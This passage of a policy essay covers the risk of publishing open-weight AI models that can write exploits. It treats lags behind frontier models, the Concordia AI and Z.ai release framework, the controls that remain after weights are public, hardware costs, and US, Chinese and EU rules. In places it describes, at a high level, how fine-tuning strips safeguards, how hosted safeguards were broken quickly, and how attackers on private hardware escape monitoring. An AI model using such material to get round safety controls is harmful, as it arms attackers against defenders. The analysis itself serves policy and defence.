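The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months on its index of general ability, so by its measures open models trail further in hacking than in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which covers all the estimates in the table.

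Five months is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to match Mythos Preview at exploit writing. GLM-5.3 performed slightly below Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, so an exact match would have taken a little longer than 4.6 months.

Fable's filters guarded this level of ability for a shorter time, because the public could not use any Mythos-class model until June 9. GLM-5.3's weights appeared 11 weeks later, and the US export order had made Fable 5 unavailable for almost three of those weeks. The filters still had a purpose after August, since Mythos 5 was much better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, but Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 in November.

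Anthropic's main evidence that the five months were useful is Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similarly capable models, about four times as many as Z.ai's partners reported. But finding a vulnerability protects users only once someone has written a patch and they have installed it. The flood of disclosures in October suggests that much of this work remained when the five months ended.

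The benefit was also uneven. Organisations in Glasswing could test their own systems with Mythos, while everyone else had to wait for patches to the software they shared with those organisations. A small company with custom code, the kind of defender Z.ai says it wants to help, gained little from the wait. Once GLM-5.3 was public, that company could scan its code with a comparable model, but anyone who wanted to attack it could use the same model.

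Z.ai's own delay was much shorter, at eleven days. That was enough time for its partners to report flaws, but seldom enough for a software maker to write and test a patch and for its customers to install it. A longer period of partner access would have given more software makers and customers time to finish, and Z.ai could still have published the weights afterward.

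## The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework and the controls left after publication

In November 2026, about three months after publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai joined Concordia AI in proposing rules for such releases. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors. It applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best models available. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

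### Four dimensions and a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from criminals to honest operators who make mistakes.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do for an attacker when no further safeguards are in the way.
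- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example through better computer security or DNA synthesis screening.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. The framework sets no score for any of the three and relies on the developer's overall judgement.

An open-weight model reaches the threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one. A hosted provider can refuse customers and monitor the rest, which keeps some of the model's dangerous capabilities from attackers. Publishing the weights ends that oversight and makes the model available to every tier of attacker at once. The developer also has to judge the model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do through fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

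How much lower the threshold for open models should be depends on how strong the hosted model's safeguards are. Safeguards that take experts days to break justify a large difference, but the difference should be small if experts need only ten minutes, as the UK AI Security Institute once did. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning APIs can override hosted models' safeguards. They also think thresholds for open models might rise over time, because outside researchers can find threats and defenders can build their own tools.

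The resilience dimension is hard to apply to published weights. Tse and colleagues note that the same model can be acceptable for a well-prepared society and unacceptable for a poorly prepared one, but a developer cannot restrict published weights to well-prepared societies. If it sets the threshold by its home country's defences, it also decides for countries with fewer security staff and older computer systems.

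### The three zones

The developer's judgement puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers an API while it considers publication |
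| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in a field such as hacking or biology | Suspends or postpones the release |

The red lines come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was written with hosted models in mind. For the yellow zone, that framework relies on know-your-customer checks, API filters and oversight of how customers use the model. A developer loses all three when it publishes the weights, so the yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open models. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it, and society's defences are the only protection left.

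### What developers should do at each stage

Tse and colleagues want developers to filter hazardous material out of the data before training. They consider this one of the most durable defences, although they accept that a user can supply the missing material in a prompt. They also want developers to predict how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards. That difference grows with model size, so it should affect how large a model developers train.

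Before release, developers should attack their own model by fine-tuning it, editing its weights and interfering with its internal activity. Auditors should get full access to the weights. Developers should then compare the model with existing tools to estimate marginal risk, and repeat the affected tests whenever they change the training, the model's tools or the form of release.

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model more capable than those needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. This has the same weakness as Moonshot's standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because as the best closed models improve, more capable models qualify for light testing. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by asking developers to review periodically whether the accumulated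 ability of open models calls for a different threshold.

After release, the developer can no longer see most uses of its model. The developer can still look for hints in the misuse of its own API, test altered versions that people post publicly, and share incident reports with other companies. Watermarks in the weights can help identify a copy, and other methods can infer which model an altered version came from. An attacker can defeat both with some effort.

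### How Z.ai's own release compares

Tse and colleagues, who include three contributors from Z.ai, present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. By their account, vetted partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's service, and Z.ai published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai did release the model in that order, but the source they cite is Z.ai's own statement of August 14, eleven days before it published the weights, so it cannot show that the evaluations were complete when the weights were published.

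The framework did not exist in August, so Z.ai did not break it, but applying it in hindsight is a fair test of what it would change. The framework explicitly allows full publication only in the green zone, where the risk must be acceptable even from copies without safeguards. On August 14, Z.ai kept the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, which suggests that it saw the risk as yellow. If so, something should have lowered the risk before August 25.

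Stronger refusal training does not seem to have worked, because Irregular's testers met no refusals from the published model. Flaw reports from Z.ai's partners had improved resilience, but eleven days left little time for patches. Z.ai does not seem to have published a fine-tuning attack on its own model, which the framework calls a necessary step.

Z.ai could answer that it released the model in stages, as the yellow zone allows. The framework does not specify whether a model must move into the green zone before the last stage. A developer could therefore restrict a model for a week or two and then publish it without showing that the risk had fallen. The framework would be stronger if it required evidence of lower risk before publication.

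### Who can still act

Once the weights are public, control passes to companies whose services an attacker might need. Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main remaining points of control.

| Who | What it can see | What it can block | How an attacker with private hardware avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site, such as Hugging Face | Uploaded files and, if it requires sign-in, who downloads them | Stripped copies and downloads by unapproved users | Downloads once, or gets a copy elsewhere |
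| Cloud company that rents out GPUs | Who pays and how much computing they use, but usually not their prompts | The customer's account | Rents nothing |
| Business that serves open models | Prompts, answers and accounts | Single requests and whole accounts | Never sends it a request |
| Licensor | Public products and whatever companies disclose | Use by companies it can identify and sue | Ignores the licence in private |

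Hosting sites are best placed to stop ordinary users from finding a copy with its safeguards already removed. The number of models makes this difficult. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Conditions on a model's use also tend to disappear when somebody alters it and uploads the new version. Software that recognises altered copies of known models could help a site find such uploads, but other sites might still accept them.

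A business that serves an open model sees the most, because every prompt passes through its servers. It can use the same classifiers and account checks as Anthropic or OpenAI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers look to companies in this position. But anyone with enough computing power can serve the same weights, so a customer whose requests are blocked can move to a less careful competitor.

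Licensors have the least power over criminals. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes. Z.ai can more easily enforce its demand that the largest hosting companies pass a security review, because those companies are few and well known. Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for the harm when somebody modifies an open-weight model and misuses it.

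### What private hardware costs

All four controls fail against someone who runs the model on their own machines, so the cost of those machines determines who can avoid the controls. Suppose a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory costs $30,000 to buy or $4 an hour to rent. These prices leave out the rest of the computer, electricity and the extra memory that a running model needs.

| Model | GPUs needed to hold the weights | Purchase | Rent per hour |
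|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35 | $1,050,000 | $140 |
| GLM-5.3 | 10 | $300,000 | $40 |
| GLM-5.3, compressed to four bits per weight | 5 | $150,000 | $20 |

Nearly all individuals and many small groups cannot afford to buy this equipment, but a large criminal organisation or a government can. Almost anyone can afford to rent it, since running GLM-5.3 for a full day would cost $960. Renting would cost as much as buying only after 7,500 hours, or about ten months of continuous use.

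Checks by cloud companies and by businesses that serve models are most useful against attackers with little money, who have to rent computing power and can lose their accounts. These attackers may still use a stolen account or a careless provider. If they are patient, they can also run a compressed model slowly from ordinary computer memory, which costs much less than GPU memory. The checks can't stop anyone from running a small model on their own machine, because a model with 8 billion parameters, the largest size in TamperBench, can run on a gaming computer.

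Researchers are also working on controls that would apply to models run on private hardware. They would encrypt the weights so that a GPU could run the model only after an authorised decryption step. Tse and colleagues call such methods promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on a model near the frontier. Requiring permission for each run would also remove much of the appeal of open weights.

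### US export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The classification did not cover published weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the classification on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

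The June order against Anthropic, an unusual use of export law, showed that the Commerce Department can still act against a named company. For years the department had held that a company exports software when it offers a download abroad, but not when foreigners merely use the software on a US server (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The government restricted access to a hosted model, which the developer could monitor and switch off, while no export rule specifically covered published weights.

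Khawam argues in Lawfare that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The November rule uses computing power as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that serve, on a large scale, companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

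This does little to stop the misuse of open models. The licence requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, a common high-end GPU, while GLM-5.3 fits on ten. The threshold counts all customers from the listed countries together, so the rule could still affect a small Chinese company, but it doesn't cover a criminal group based elsewhere. The bureau aims to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. If that works, it could delay future open-weight releases, because most of the strongest ones come from China.

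### China's proposed controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover models that contain restricted technology when a company deploys them abroad, but not access through an API, a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public would also be exempt, and open-source technology would get simpler export licensing. The consultation closed on November 15. Exporters must register certain transfers until the rules are final.

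China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists controls closer to ordinary state secrecy, covering models trained on key national data and agents that serve defence or core government work.

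The draft cannot affect GLM-5.3, whose weights were public before the proposal. A successor that is good at finding flaws might need a licence before publication, and much would then depend on how the ministry applies the simpler procedure. Exempting API access makes sense for nonproliferation, because a Chinese provider can monitor its foreign customers. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

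### EU rules and the American bills

The EU's AI Act already covers general-purpose models, both open and closed. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out the details. Tse and colleagues write that providers of openly licensed models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because a developer cannot easily monitor an open model afterwards.

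Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change significantly alters its capabilities or systemic risk. The rule is sensible for a company that adapts a model for sale. A person who removes a model's refusals and posts the result anonymously might also qualify as a provider, but a regulator would have to identify them before enforcing the rule.

The United States has no comparable law, though several proposals would go further than the EU's rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more proposals that were out by December: a draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department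 that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR is the strictest on releases because it would require developers to get approval before each one.

For open weights, the regulator would have to use these powers before publication. It would also have little leverage over a developer in Beijing, except perhaps through American hosting sites and cloud companies. A licensing law might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

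### The case for publishing by default

Supporters of open release point first to research. Outsiders can examine a model's internal workings, repeat a developer's tests and check its claims only if they have the weights. Much of what is known about safeguards depends on this access. The independent retests of TAR and the attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models were possible because the developers had published their weights. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute could test Mythos 5 without its safeguards only by using a version that had them switched off.

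Openness also helps competition. A small company can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone else. Tse and colleagues add that communities can fine-tune models for languages that large companies neglect. There is little direct evidence of the economic value. *Beyond the Binary* relies mostly on studies of open-source software, including an estimate that it adds about 2.2% to national GDP in the long run, and open models may not follow the same pattern.

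Several writers argue that restrictions would also fail to achieve their purpose. An article in Just Security says that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority because most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. If users are going to download an open model anyway, he would prefer that they download one whose developer has worked on its safety.

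These are good reasons to publish most models, but weaker reasons to publish the most capable model immediately. TamperBench's results came from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so a good deal of safety research can be done without frontier models. Defence depends more on the newest models, because a defender with an old model may miss flaws that an attacker with a new one can find.

### Stages and ceilings

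Staged release is meant to keep most of these benefits. The developer gives the model to vetted researchers and defenders first, learns from their work, and widens access if the results are good. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that each step depend on demonstrated safety. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

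The main advantage of releasing a model in stages is that the developer can reverse every stage before the last. Publication is permanent, so waiting is valuable whenever new evidence might change the decision to publish. However, a stage protects people only if somebody uses the time it provides, and a controlled download is only as secure as the least careful person who receives the file.

Others would withhold any model above a fixed level of danger. This is the purpose of the framework's red zone, and the American bills would let a regulator enforce something similar. The best argument for a ceiling is that withholding a model delays its benefits, many of which the developer can still provide through a hosted service, while publishing a model that could help to start a pandemic might cause irreversible harm. A ceiling also stops small increases in danger from adding up, because it doesn't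 move when a competitor publishes a model.

The strongest objection is that one developer's decision to withhold a model may achieve little. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If another developer publishes an equal model within that time, withholding only delays public access, and small defenders go without the model during the delay.

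The objection is much weaker if all the leading developers observe the same ceiling, which would require at least the United States and China to agree on one. An American ceiling alone would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot, which published the two most capable open-weight models for hacking in 2026. In September, according to AsiaOne, the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Talks on a shared ceiling could start there.
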